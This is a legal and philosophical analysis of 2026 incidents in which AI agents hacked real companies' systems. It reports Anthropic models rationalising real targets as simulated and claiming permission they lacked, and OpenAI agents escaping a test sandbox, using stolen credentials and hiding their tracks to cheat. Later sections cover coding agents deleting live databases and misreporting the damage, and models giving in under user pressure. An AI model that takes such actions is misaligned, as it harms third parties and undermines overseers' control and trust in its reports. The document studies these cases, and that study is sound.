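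Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It called the company real in 89% of its answers and did not claim it was simulated, but it claimed to have permission in 75%. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behavior. A notice forbidding access cut the share of restarts in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Without prompting, it raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of restarts.

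The remaining model, an early version of Opus 4.6, tried to give up its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. In its reasoning, the model never questioned whether it had permission, and it considered in only about 1% of cases that it might be attacking someone unconnected with the exercise.

#### Possible causes and outside checks

Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. Many of its training tasks take place in simulations, so the models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Training on tasks where the right response is to accept failure and stop seems to reduce the bias. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

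In a simulated repeat of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Of two newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did so only when they had written that their surroundings were fake, which in this case was true.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people understand these incidents. It has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation of them lasting at least eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published the results. It has published other work on Anthropic since September, including a review of part of the company's August risk report by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but neither is this investigation.

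### How well the legal categories fit

Suppose it is a crime to enter a computer system knowing that it belongs to an outsider and that you have no permission. If a human tester had behaved like these models, a court would have to decide what he knew about each of those facts. Anthropic's own liability would depend instead on what its staff knew and did.

The models entered the systems on purpose, in the functional sense, because they chose this as a way to find the hidden text and worked at it for hours. There is no sign that they aimed to harm the owners. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the harm would be a side effect if the models would have left the systems alone had they already had the text. Anthropic does not report testing this, but the research model was ready to end an impossible task, which suggests that it was not breaking in for its own sake.

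Opus 4.7 comes closest to *knowledge*, because it repeatedly described the company as real. But it also said it had permission, and its behaviour changed when the investigators told it otherwise. When they asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company, the model always conceded that it had none. It could therefore work out the truth when pressed, but a person who would realise something if he thought about it does not yet know it, and the same reasoning applies to the model.

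The experiment with the unambiguous line does not show whether Mythos 5 already knew that the target was real. The model stopped when given the line, which seems to count against knowledge. If it had already known, the line would have added nothing new. But a model that knew and was pretending otherwise might also have stopped, because the line removed its excuse as well as any doubt it had.

*Wilful blindness* is a poor fit for Mythos 5, even though the model kept explaining away the obvious. It never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real, but failing to check is not the deliberate avoidance that *Global-Tech* requires. When it admitted a risk, it was usually as a hedge, such as a 10% chance, which is well short of the high probability that both *Global-Tech* and the Model Penal Code require. The Code would also excuse the model if it actually believed that the target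 was simulated. Mythos 5 wrote that it believed this, but the investigation has made that claim hard to trust. The research model fits the category even less well, because it looked for the answer and got it wrong.

Recklessness is the closest fit for Mythos 5, because it had written down the danger before it acted. In one of the restarts with added evidence, it wrote that it was looking at either the real software library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless", which sounds very much like conscious disregard of a risk.

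Two problems remain. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the model's admissions had almost disappeared by the time it published the program. With a human defendant, a court might look to an earlier moment, as it could with a driver who knew he was drowsy, set off anyway and then fell asleep. It is less clear that a model's earlier state carries forward as a driver's decision does. The second problem is that most of the admissions came from copies that the investigators had paused and questioned. They show what the model was disposed to say, but nobody asked it those questions during the original run.

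Anthropic also uses "recklessness" more loosely than lawyers do, to mean a tendency to persist with a task even when this could lead to harm. A model could have that tendency without noticing the risk.

*Negligence* is easier to establish, because it requires no awareness of the risk. Anthropic said in July that a human participant who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. We can say that the model fell below the standard of a careful person without deciding what, if anything, it believed.

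The same difficulty could arise in the archive case. Suppose the agent read in the backup log that no other copy existed, wrote that the log was probably out of date, and deleted the folder. We could say that it *knew* it was destroying the only copy only if we had some reason to think that what it wrote did not reflect what was guiding its behaviour. Even to call it reckless, we would need reason to think it had registered the risk at all.

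### Whether mental words are justified

Some researchers think we should not describe models as having intentions. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI models "scheme", or covertly pursue their own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They see similar faults in research on scheming, including a lack of proper controls and the use of mental language that the evidence does not justify. Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, has also warned against saying that language models believe, know or intend things.

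Anthropic's investigation meets some of these objections. It began with only seven runs, but the investigators restarted them many times and compared the effects of real, fake and unaltered evidence. It is more vulnerable to the complaint about theory. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and what the evidence showed. Anyone who uses terms such as "biased reasoning" and "rationalisation" assumes that there is something underneath the text for the reasoning to distort.

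A critic could explain much of what happened without attributing beliefs to the model. A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before. Mythos 5 had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, many of its training tasks were simulations, and it had already written repeatedly that the internet was simulated. It is hardly surprising that it kept writing this. Separate instances judged the evidence differently because they were continuing different texts. The explanation also fits the way reminders lost their effect after a few steps. It fits the jump in admissions of possible harm, from almost zero to about 40%, after the software condensed the long record of the run for the second time, since a settled belief should not depend so much on how the record is summarised.

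The explanation works less well for what the model did. When the investigators made it clear that its original target was real, it sometimes looked for a simulated one that would serve the same end. Gervais and Nay's agent also switched methods and kept its goal. If the critic replies that goal-directed behaviour is itself a pattern that models have learned to continue, and continuing it includes finding new means to the same end when circumstances change, then the critic is describing a functional intention in different words. Ward and colleagues make a related complaint that when researchers write that a system acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive, the meaning is unclear unless someone says how to test the claim.

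So it seems reasonable to say that these models intended to complete their tasks, as long as "intended" means only that. The case for saying that they *believed* or *knew* something about the harm is weaker, and the critics have a good point here. When we say that a person believes a building is occupied, we expect that belief to affect what he says and does, both now and next week. Mythos 5's statements and actions stopped matching after fairly small changes to the evidence.

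That result may mean that the model had no unified belief about its surroundings, only separate habits of writing and acting that responded to different cues. Or the model may have had a belief that guided its actions and differed from what it wrote. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by finding the internal activity that corresponds to "this is real" and altering it without changing the text. If the model's answers and actions then changed together across many unrelated tasks, it would be fair to speak of a belief. If they changed separately or not at all, the critics would have the better explanation. In its September assessment, Anthropic only read the internal activity and did not alter it, so it could not settle the question.

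Researchers could run Ward and colleagues' test for intentions on a larger scale, with variations such as supplying the hidden text partway through a run, offering an honest way to get it, or making the harm certain whatever the model did. Each side should record its predictions beforehand. If describing the model in terms of goals predicts its behaviour in new situations better than describing the patterns in its text, there is a good scientific reason to keep describing it in terms of goals. Summerfield and colleagues object to weak evidence and loose interpretation, so results of this kind should matter to them.

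Someone who thinks that only a conscious being can intend anything could accept all of these results and still refuse to call the agent's behavior intentional. But a court would want to know whether the agent would have spared the archive if the missing backup had been more prominent in the log, and an experiment could answer that.

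## Whether a developer's guilty mind can be proved

Even if an experiment settled what an agent knew, a prosecutor would still have to prove the developer's own guilty mind to convict the developer. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. A person who did the same could have gone to prison, but nobody at these companies appears to have wanted the break-ins.

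### The disclosures

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had deliberately left some safeguards off, and the test machines could reach the outside world only through one piece of another company's software. On 9 July the agents found a flaw in that software and got onto the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The break-in was part of an effort to cheat on the test. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), an outside investigation found that around 700 agents took part.

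Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The admission led Anthropic to search its own test records, and it disclosed three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth in September. Meta made a similar disclosure in August, and Google did so in September.

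Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue, which Slabe thinks was sensible for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August, but under consumer-protection laws. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that a month later the FBI had still not publicly announced any investigation. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", a description that fits none of the four companies on the known facts.

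### What the hacking law requires

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits seven kinds of conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*. The table shows the offences closest to these break-ins and the state of mind each requires.

| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage needed |
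| Sending harmful code or commands | Knowingly sending them (no break-in needed) | Intentional |
| Causing damage recklessly | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless |
| Causing damage and loss | Intentional access without authorisation | None needed |

A person can intentionally use a computer without realising that he isn't allowed to, for example by logging into a stranger's account that he mistakes for his own. The Justice Department therefore expects prosecutors to show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made his access unauthorised, according to guidance quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

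OpenAI's staff meant to run a test. As far as anyone has shown, they did not mean to enter Hugging Face's computers and did not know that the agents were there. The agents were trying to do well in the test. Attributing that purpose to OpenAI would not prove a guilty mind, because trying to get a good test result is not a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the agents entered the machines intentionally and knew the facts that made this unauthorised, and then attribute that intent and knowledge to the company.

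There is some evidence of awareness in OpenAI's case. The agents used stolen credentials and tried to hide what they had done, and both would suggest guilty knowledge in a human burglar. But Slabe describes the concealment as part of an effort to cheat, so the agents may have been hiding from OpenAI's testers rather than from Hugging Face. They could have known that cheating was forbidden without knowing whose computers they were using. A case against Anthropic would be harder, because Anthropic had told its models that the targets were simulated, and some of the models wrote as though they believed it.

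Cohen and colleagues see an easier route, arguing that a company may be guilty of causing damage recklessly if it switches off safeguards and leaves a highly capable model connected to outside networks. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, also told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Switching off the safeguards may well have been reckless, but for the offence Cohen and colleagues describe, recklessness is enough only for the damage. Somebody must still have entered the computer intentionally, which is different from running a dangerous test.

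The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit. The defendants had chosen to access other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried, though not very effectively, to keep its agents out of them. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread without doing harm, but it copied itself too fast and crashed machines at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, though not the damage. In a 2021 civil case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had accidentally damaged a car's system.

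Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a "violation", so they face the same obstacle. The obstacle remained after June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. That overstates the order's effect, because an executive order can make a prosecution more likely but cannot remove an element of the crime.

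Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". This seems the right reading of the statute. Sokhansanj (2026) also says in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

### If the agents had been employees

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident would make the report read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

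If the agents had been employees, an American court could probably have convicted OpenAI. Under *respondeat superior*, OpenAI could not have escaped liability by saying that it never wanted the break-in, just as Hilton's orders to its purchasing agent did not protect Hilton. OpenAI could have argued that employees who cheat on their employer's test are not trying to benefit the employer, since they spoil the results it wanted. But the court in Sun-Diamond accepted a very muddled idea of helping the company. In England, treating the agents as employees would not be enough, because they would be a few hundred junior testers, not senior managers.

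Ohm's test shows vividly that the conduct was the kind the law forbids, but changing "agent" to "employee" also leads us to assume a guilty mind. When we read that an employee used stolen credentials, we assume he understood that they were stolen and that the computer belonged to someone else, because an adult normally would. Whether an agent understood those things is in dispute.

It also gives a different answer for Anthropic. The rewritten report would describe employees whose boss had told them they were attacking practice machines with no connection to the internet. At first, this would sound more like a workplace accident that was the boss's fault than a confession. It would sound worse as the employees came across more evidence that the machines were real.

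Ohm's test works best as an argument that the law has a gap, and he does not treat it as proof that OpenAI is guilty under existing law. At the same hearing, he said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He suggested consumer-protection law and ordinary civil claims as alternatives, and encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

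Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, is more cautious. He told Tucker that an agent may be doing something intentionally, but that this would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies", because breaking in was not their purpose. His conclusion is sound, but his reason is incomplete, because the same lack of purpose would not protect a company whose human employee had broken in. The companies are protected because the criminal law does not yet treat an AI agent as an employee whose state of mind can count as theirs. A court could change that, as the Supreme Court did when it extended a civil rule to the New York Central railway in 1909, although that case involved human managers, and nobody doubted that they could intend something.

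### Whether repetition turns ignorance into knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thinks it unlikely that a company could deny having acted at least knowingly.

His argument has the advantage of requiring no view about agents' minds. It also matches how we would judge the hosting company in the deleted-archive example. If its agent had already destroyed two customers' only copies and the company had not changed the agent's permissions, we would blame the company for the third loss even if nobody there knew the third folder existed.

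But Kajunju's argument supports recklessness better than knowledge, which requires practical certainty. A developer that has read about four companies' break-ins knows that such things happen, but not that its own agents will get out during a particular test, let alone that they are inside a particular company's servers. Marjorie Knoller's conviction is a closer parallel, because her guilt depended on her awareness that walking her dogs was dangerous, not on certainty that they would kill someone that day. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the similar example of a tiger owner who has not locked the cage.

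The timing of the incidents also matters more than their number. Anthropic found its first three break-ins only because OpenAI's admission prompted it to look, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything either. A company cannot be warned by an incident it has not discovered, so three break-ins discovered on the same day amount to one warning. Kajunju's argument is therefore fairly weak for the incidents disclosed in July and much stronger for any test a developer has run since with safeguards off and a route to the internet.

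Adding up what employees know, as the court did with the Bank of New England, could help a prosecutor with the earlier incidents. Perhaps one engineer knew about the link to the outside, another knew that the safeguards were off, and a third knew how good the models were at finding flaws. Between them, they would have known that the test was dangerous. But the statute requires an intention to enter Hugging Face's computers, and their combined knowledge would not amount to that.

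A developer would be wilfully blind if it stopped reading its test records after July because it feared what it would find. Anthropic instead searched its records and published the results.

On Elise Bant's theory, a company's intentions lie in its systems, so the question is what OpenAI had set up its tests to do. They were meant to make agents hack, but only into test machines, so the first escape looks like a failure of the system rather than its purpose. If a developer kept the same setup after several escapes, a court could more reasonably conclude that the developer had accepted occasional break-ins as a consequence of testing. Australia's corporate culture provisions would raise much the same question. The American hacking statute has no equivalent provisions, and a prosecutor would still need to show that the access was intentional.

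### When the user supplies the intent

In the Florida State University case, the person alleged to have a guilty mind is a ChatGPT user. OpenAI faces a state criminal inquiry into the chatbot's exchanges with the accused man, as well as at least two civil suits in Florida that make different claims.

Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly presenting ChatGPT as safe while exposing minors to harmful material, including material about self-harm and violence. In July the case moved to a federal court under Judge Aileen Cannon, though Lau and colleagues note that she could still decline to hear it. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for younger users. The suit concerns what the company told the public and how it treated children, so Florida does not have to prove that OpenAI shared a killer's plan.

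In the other suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that the company could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Whether OpenAI "could have known" depends partly on whether its model counts as part of the company. The model processed every word of the messages, even if no employee saw them. If the law treated that processing as the company's knowledge, OpenAI would have known whatever the messages revealed, and the dispute would be over how much they revealed. But a company that runs a popular chatbot would then know about every plan that any user had typed into it, which seems far too broad a standard for a criminal case. A narrower rule might count only what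 the company's own monitoring had flagged as dangerous.

Even if OpenAI knew that a user was planning a crime, it would not normally be an accomplice, because an accomplice has to intend that the crime succeed. The user's intent cannot be attributed to OpenAI, even under *respondeat superior*, because a customer does not work for the company. A librarian who finds a book on firearms for a stranger does not take on the stranger's purpose, though we would blame the librarian severely if the stranger had said he wanted the book to help him commit a crime.

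OpenAI's answer is therefore more relevant to negligence, which depends on what a careful company would have foreseen and done. OpenAI could be found negligent even if it had a guilty mind only in the weakest sense. Uthmeier's claim that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person uses the same reasoning as Ohm's test and has the same weakness. A person who gave those answers would be guilty of murder only if he had understood what they were for and meant to help.

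### What lawmakers have proposed

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Hawley had said he wanted to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

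According to the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

On this account, the bill would close the gap for developers, because a developer could be liable even if nobody at the company had intentionally entered a computer. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, which is lower than the recklessness that Hawley described. Even that would be easy to prove against the largest developers, because they test how well their models can hack and could hardly deny knowing that the models are capable of it. A trial would then be about whether the safeguards were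 reasonable. That is a good test for making a company pay, but a weak basis for imprisoning its executives, which Murphy has said could happen.

Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral between technologies. Congress could avoid that objection by making it a crime to recklessly release any program that breaks into computers. Such a rule would cover someone who carelessly released a program like Morris's as well as a careless AI developer.

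The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), known as the GUARD Act, would make it a crime to offer the public a chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or solicits, induces or coerces them to commit suicide, self-injury or violence. The maximum fine would be $250,000 per offence. The bill requires no state of mind in the chatbot. The company would have to know what its product does, or consciously ignore the signs, but would not have to know about the particular conversation.

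The Senate Judiciary Committee sent an amended version of the bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, and PYMNTS reports that an essentially identical bill is before the House. The committee raised the fine from $100,000 but narrowed the offences. Under the original text, a company could be guilty if it knew its chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors for sexual conduct. The new text requires the company to know, or recklessly disregard, that the chatbot does solicit them. The violence offence originally protected users of any age but now protects only minors, so it would not apply to the Florida State University shooting, where the accused man was 20.

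Florida's attorney general wants a broader law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Such a law could be fair or very harsh, depending on what it requires the company to have known. If a chatbot "participates" whenever a criminal finds its answers useful, a company could face a heavy fine because its chatbot answered a question that any librarian would have answered.

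California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies only to civil cases in which someone claims that an AI system harmed them and sues a defendant that developed, modified or used it. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which rules out the kind of argument that Air Canada tried. But the law does not add a mental element, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. OpenAI could therefore still argue in a California court that it could not have known what a user was planning.

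Other proposals would also avoid the need to prove a guilty mind. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles to third parties' civil suits against AI developers. Slabe proposes a criminal offence modelled on Britain's failure-to-prevent-fraud law. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the company had developed and deployed it, with internal use counting as deployment. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

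Slabe prefers this offence to treating agents as employees, because *respondeat superior* ignores how careful the company was. He also points out that American law already convicts some people without proof that they knew of the wrongdoing. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a senior officer's conviction for violations by his company's employees, while leaving a defence for officers who were powerless to prevent them. Slabe acknowledges that his offence is in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. A conviction for it would therefore reflect what the company did wrong more accurately than a conviction for intentional hacking based on an agent's state of mind.

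The federal proposals face political resistance. On 29 September, the day before the Senate hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China than about liability.

### The records that would decide a case

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to run a test with fewer safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. They say that these records can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The same records could also be the best evidence for the charge. If they show that an engineer warned that the outside link might let the agents escape, and that a manager went ahead to save a week, the prosecutor has written evidence that the manager consciously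 disregarded a risk. If they show instead that staff checked the link and wrongly concluded that it was secure, the staff were at most negligent.

The most useful records for proving *knowledge* in OpenAI's case would be those from 9 July until the agents lost access to Hugging Face. A prosecutor would want the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring systems, the times people opened them, and the messages those people then sent. If someone at the company had seen the agents inside Hugging Face's servers and let them continue, that person would have known about the unauthorised access while it was happening. The defence could still argue that failing to stop a program is different from entering a computer. However, OpenAI did not identify its own models as the intruders until days after Hugging Face's announcement, which suggests that nobody had noticed. That is evidence of poor monitoring, but not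 of a guilty mind unless someone had already warned that the monitoring was inadequate.

For Anthropic, investigators would want the contract and correspondence with the outside partner that helped run its tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding for the open internet connection, and the correspondence should show who was supposed to close it and whether anyone had asked. In the Florida cases, investigators would want any automatic warnings about the accused man's messages, the rules for sending such warnings to a human reviewer, and the reviewer's decisions.

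The agents' written reasoning should be part of the evidence too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that developers should have to preserve it. But if an agent wrote that it recognised a server was real, the note would be evidence of what the *company* knew only if someone there had read it in time.

If prosecutors can use such records to convict a company, its lawyers may advise it to keep fewer of them. Slabe's offence has the advantage of giving a developer a reason to record its precautions, because it would have to prove they were reasonable.

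## What a model's confession is worth

When an AI agent does damage, people often ask it why, and its answer can become the best-known evidence in the case. A model's confession is much weaker evidence than a signed confession from a human technician, which would give a prosecutor most of what he needed. Parts of the model's confession can still be useful.

### Three confessions

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. While working in a test copy of the system, it had a problem with its login details. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud host.

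PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given", guessed instead of checking, and run the command without understanding it. Crane presented this as the agent "on the record, in writing".

Railway's records support the account of what the agent did. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed on Railway's behalf that the agent had found the key on the user's machine and sent the delete command. But the agent called the deletion irreversible, and Railway later said it had restored the data, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. Crane had also believed the loss was permanent, because the backups appeared to be gone. The agent quoted two rules. It admitted breaking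 the first, which was never to guess. The second was about git, a tool for tracking changes to code, which the agent had not used to delete the volume. It had arguably broken the spirit of that rule too, but its claim to have violated "every principle" sounds more like remorseful prose than a careful finding.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) concluded from the confession that the agent "'knew' it was in the wrong". Taken literally, though, the confession makes the agent look less culpable. By writing that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, the agent admitted carelessness but denied knowing that it was destroying live data. Under the Model Penal Code, that would be negligence, or recklessness if the agent had noticed the risk. But nobody can confirm from the commands that the agent made this guess.

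In the second case, from July 2025, the agent was wrong about something its user could check. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, had told an agent made by the company Replit not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted his live database, as Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed (Fortune, 2025). It admitted to a catastrophic error and, according to Tom's Hardware, wrote that it had "panicked". It also told Lemkin that he could not undo the damage. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he later found he could. The Stack points out that this was already in Replit's own documentation.

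A user requested the third confession. In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it produced a sexualised image of two young girls. A user then asked it to write a "heartfelt apology note". Grok wrote that it deeply regretted the incident and that its developer, xAI, was reviewing what had happened. When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok told its critics to "maybe log off". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces both replies.

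Many news outlets reported the apology without mentioning the request that prompted it. Others relied on different replies from Grok. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* attributed an admission to X because the chatbot had told a user that it had "reviewed recent interactions". According to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, xAI itself sent Reuters only an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies". There was evidence of the wider problem that didn't depend on Grok's statements. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

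| What the model stated | Evidence apart from the model's word |
|---|---|
| PocketOS: it deleted the volume without being asked | Railway confirmed the command, and Crane confirmed that nobody had asked for it |
| PocketOS: it guessed that only the test system would be affected | None |
| Replit: it deleted the live database | The chief executive confirmed it |
| Replit: nobody could undo the deletion | False, because the rollback worked |
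| Replit: it panicked | None |
| Grok: it made the image | Grok had posted the image publicly |
| Grok: xAI was reviewing the matter | None from xAI, and Grok was still producing such images days later |

### How a model composes an explanation

When Crane asked his question, the model received the text of the conversation so far, including the commands it had run, their results and the rules it was supposed to follow. It then wrote a reply consistent with that text. It could describe its actions fairly accurately because the text recorded them. But the text might not have included the cause of its decision unless the model had written down its reasoning at the time, and the reply would sound equally confident either way.

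*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a way to show that a model can report a choice it had not made. We ask a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". We repeat this game many times with the model's randomness switched off, so that it is in the same state every time. We then switch the randomness on and ask which number it chose. If it answers 7 in one game and 3 in another, it cannot have been reporting a number it had already picked in each game, because the games were identical until it answered.

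Shkolnikov uses *deferred commitment* to name the mistake of treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice or reason. The Replit agent's "I panicked" could be such a report. The argument has a limit, because something must have made the agent issue its command, whereas nothing in the number game required the model to choose before the end. So the agent may have had a reason, and may even have reported it correctly, but its report doesn't prove either.

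A model will also explain things that never happened. The blog AI Weirdness describes chats with no history in which its writer complained to ChatGPT about advice it had never given. ChatGPT apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive, and for advising her to swap a cow for three beans. It may have recognised these complaints as jokes and played along, but that is less plausible for a complaint about radishes. Told that it had recommended planting them too late, ChatGPT apologised, explained that it had relied on generic timing better suited to tomatoes, and promised to do better.

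*Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes a more cautious reply, from Microsoft's Copilot. A user began a chat by saying that an earlier answer had cost him $130. Copilot said it was sorry to hear that and asked what the topic had been. It didn't invent a reason for the mistake, but it also didn't say that it had no record of the mistake.

### How often models give way

These are anecdotes, and someone looking for silly apologies will find them. Researchers have measured something similar more systematically by letting a model answer a question and then telling it the answer is wrong.

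*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) collected 32,340 replies to such challenges from 14 models. The models apologised in 33% of replies, but kept their original claim in 59% of those replies. They apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, although the strong challenges contained no better arguments. On the factual questions, about 96% of the original answers were right. An apology is therefore better evidence of how annoyed the user sounded than of whether the model made a mistake.

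Models also change their answers when challenged, at rates that vary a lot with the model and the wording. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, and asserting something false changed 15% to 34%. Under pressure, the two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned right answers for wrong ones about 42% of the time, but corrected wrong answers only 12.5% to 14% of the time. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that a user who doubts a correct answer is the least likely to notice that the retraction is wrong.

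A model is right to give way when it has made a mistake. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tried to distinguish this kind of correction from simply giving in to the user. They replayed conversations with eleven leading models about 760,000 times, with and without one line of disagreement from the user. Some of the questions were arithmetic problems. Under most kinds of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the problem, and when it did, it ended with the right answer about 85% to 94% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave in. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku switched in 98% of the replies in which it showed no working, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

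Their moral questions are closer to an accusation. In one, a narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable 21 times out of 21, then called it wrong after the user said so fairly confidently. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers to any of the moral questions. So whether a model agrees that it acted wrongly may depend on which model it is, and on whether the user asks an open question or says that it did.

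None of these studies accused a model of something it had done as an agent. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, came closer by telling fifteen models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other of two texts. Nine almost always noticed, and the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. Most models could evidently check the claim against their earlier reply, which was still in the conversation. When that reply gave a choice without reasons, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%. When the user described the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

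This suggests that a model with a full log in front of it will often resist a false account of what it did, but is more easily persuaded to change its view of whether it was right to do it. The Claude models that broke into real systems also changed their answers depending on how investigators phrased the question.

### Evidence that self-reports carry information

What a model says about itself is not necessarily all fiction. When a model rereads a conversation, it has access to the internal activity that the earlier text produced as well as the text, so a later answer could in principle draw on whatever led to the act.

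In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether this ever happens. They identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added that pattern while a model was working, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could not have read it there. The best models succeeded only about 20% of the time, which Wu lists among the weaknesses of AI judges. But they hardly ever reported an unusual thought when the researchers had added nothing, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

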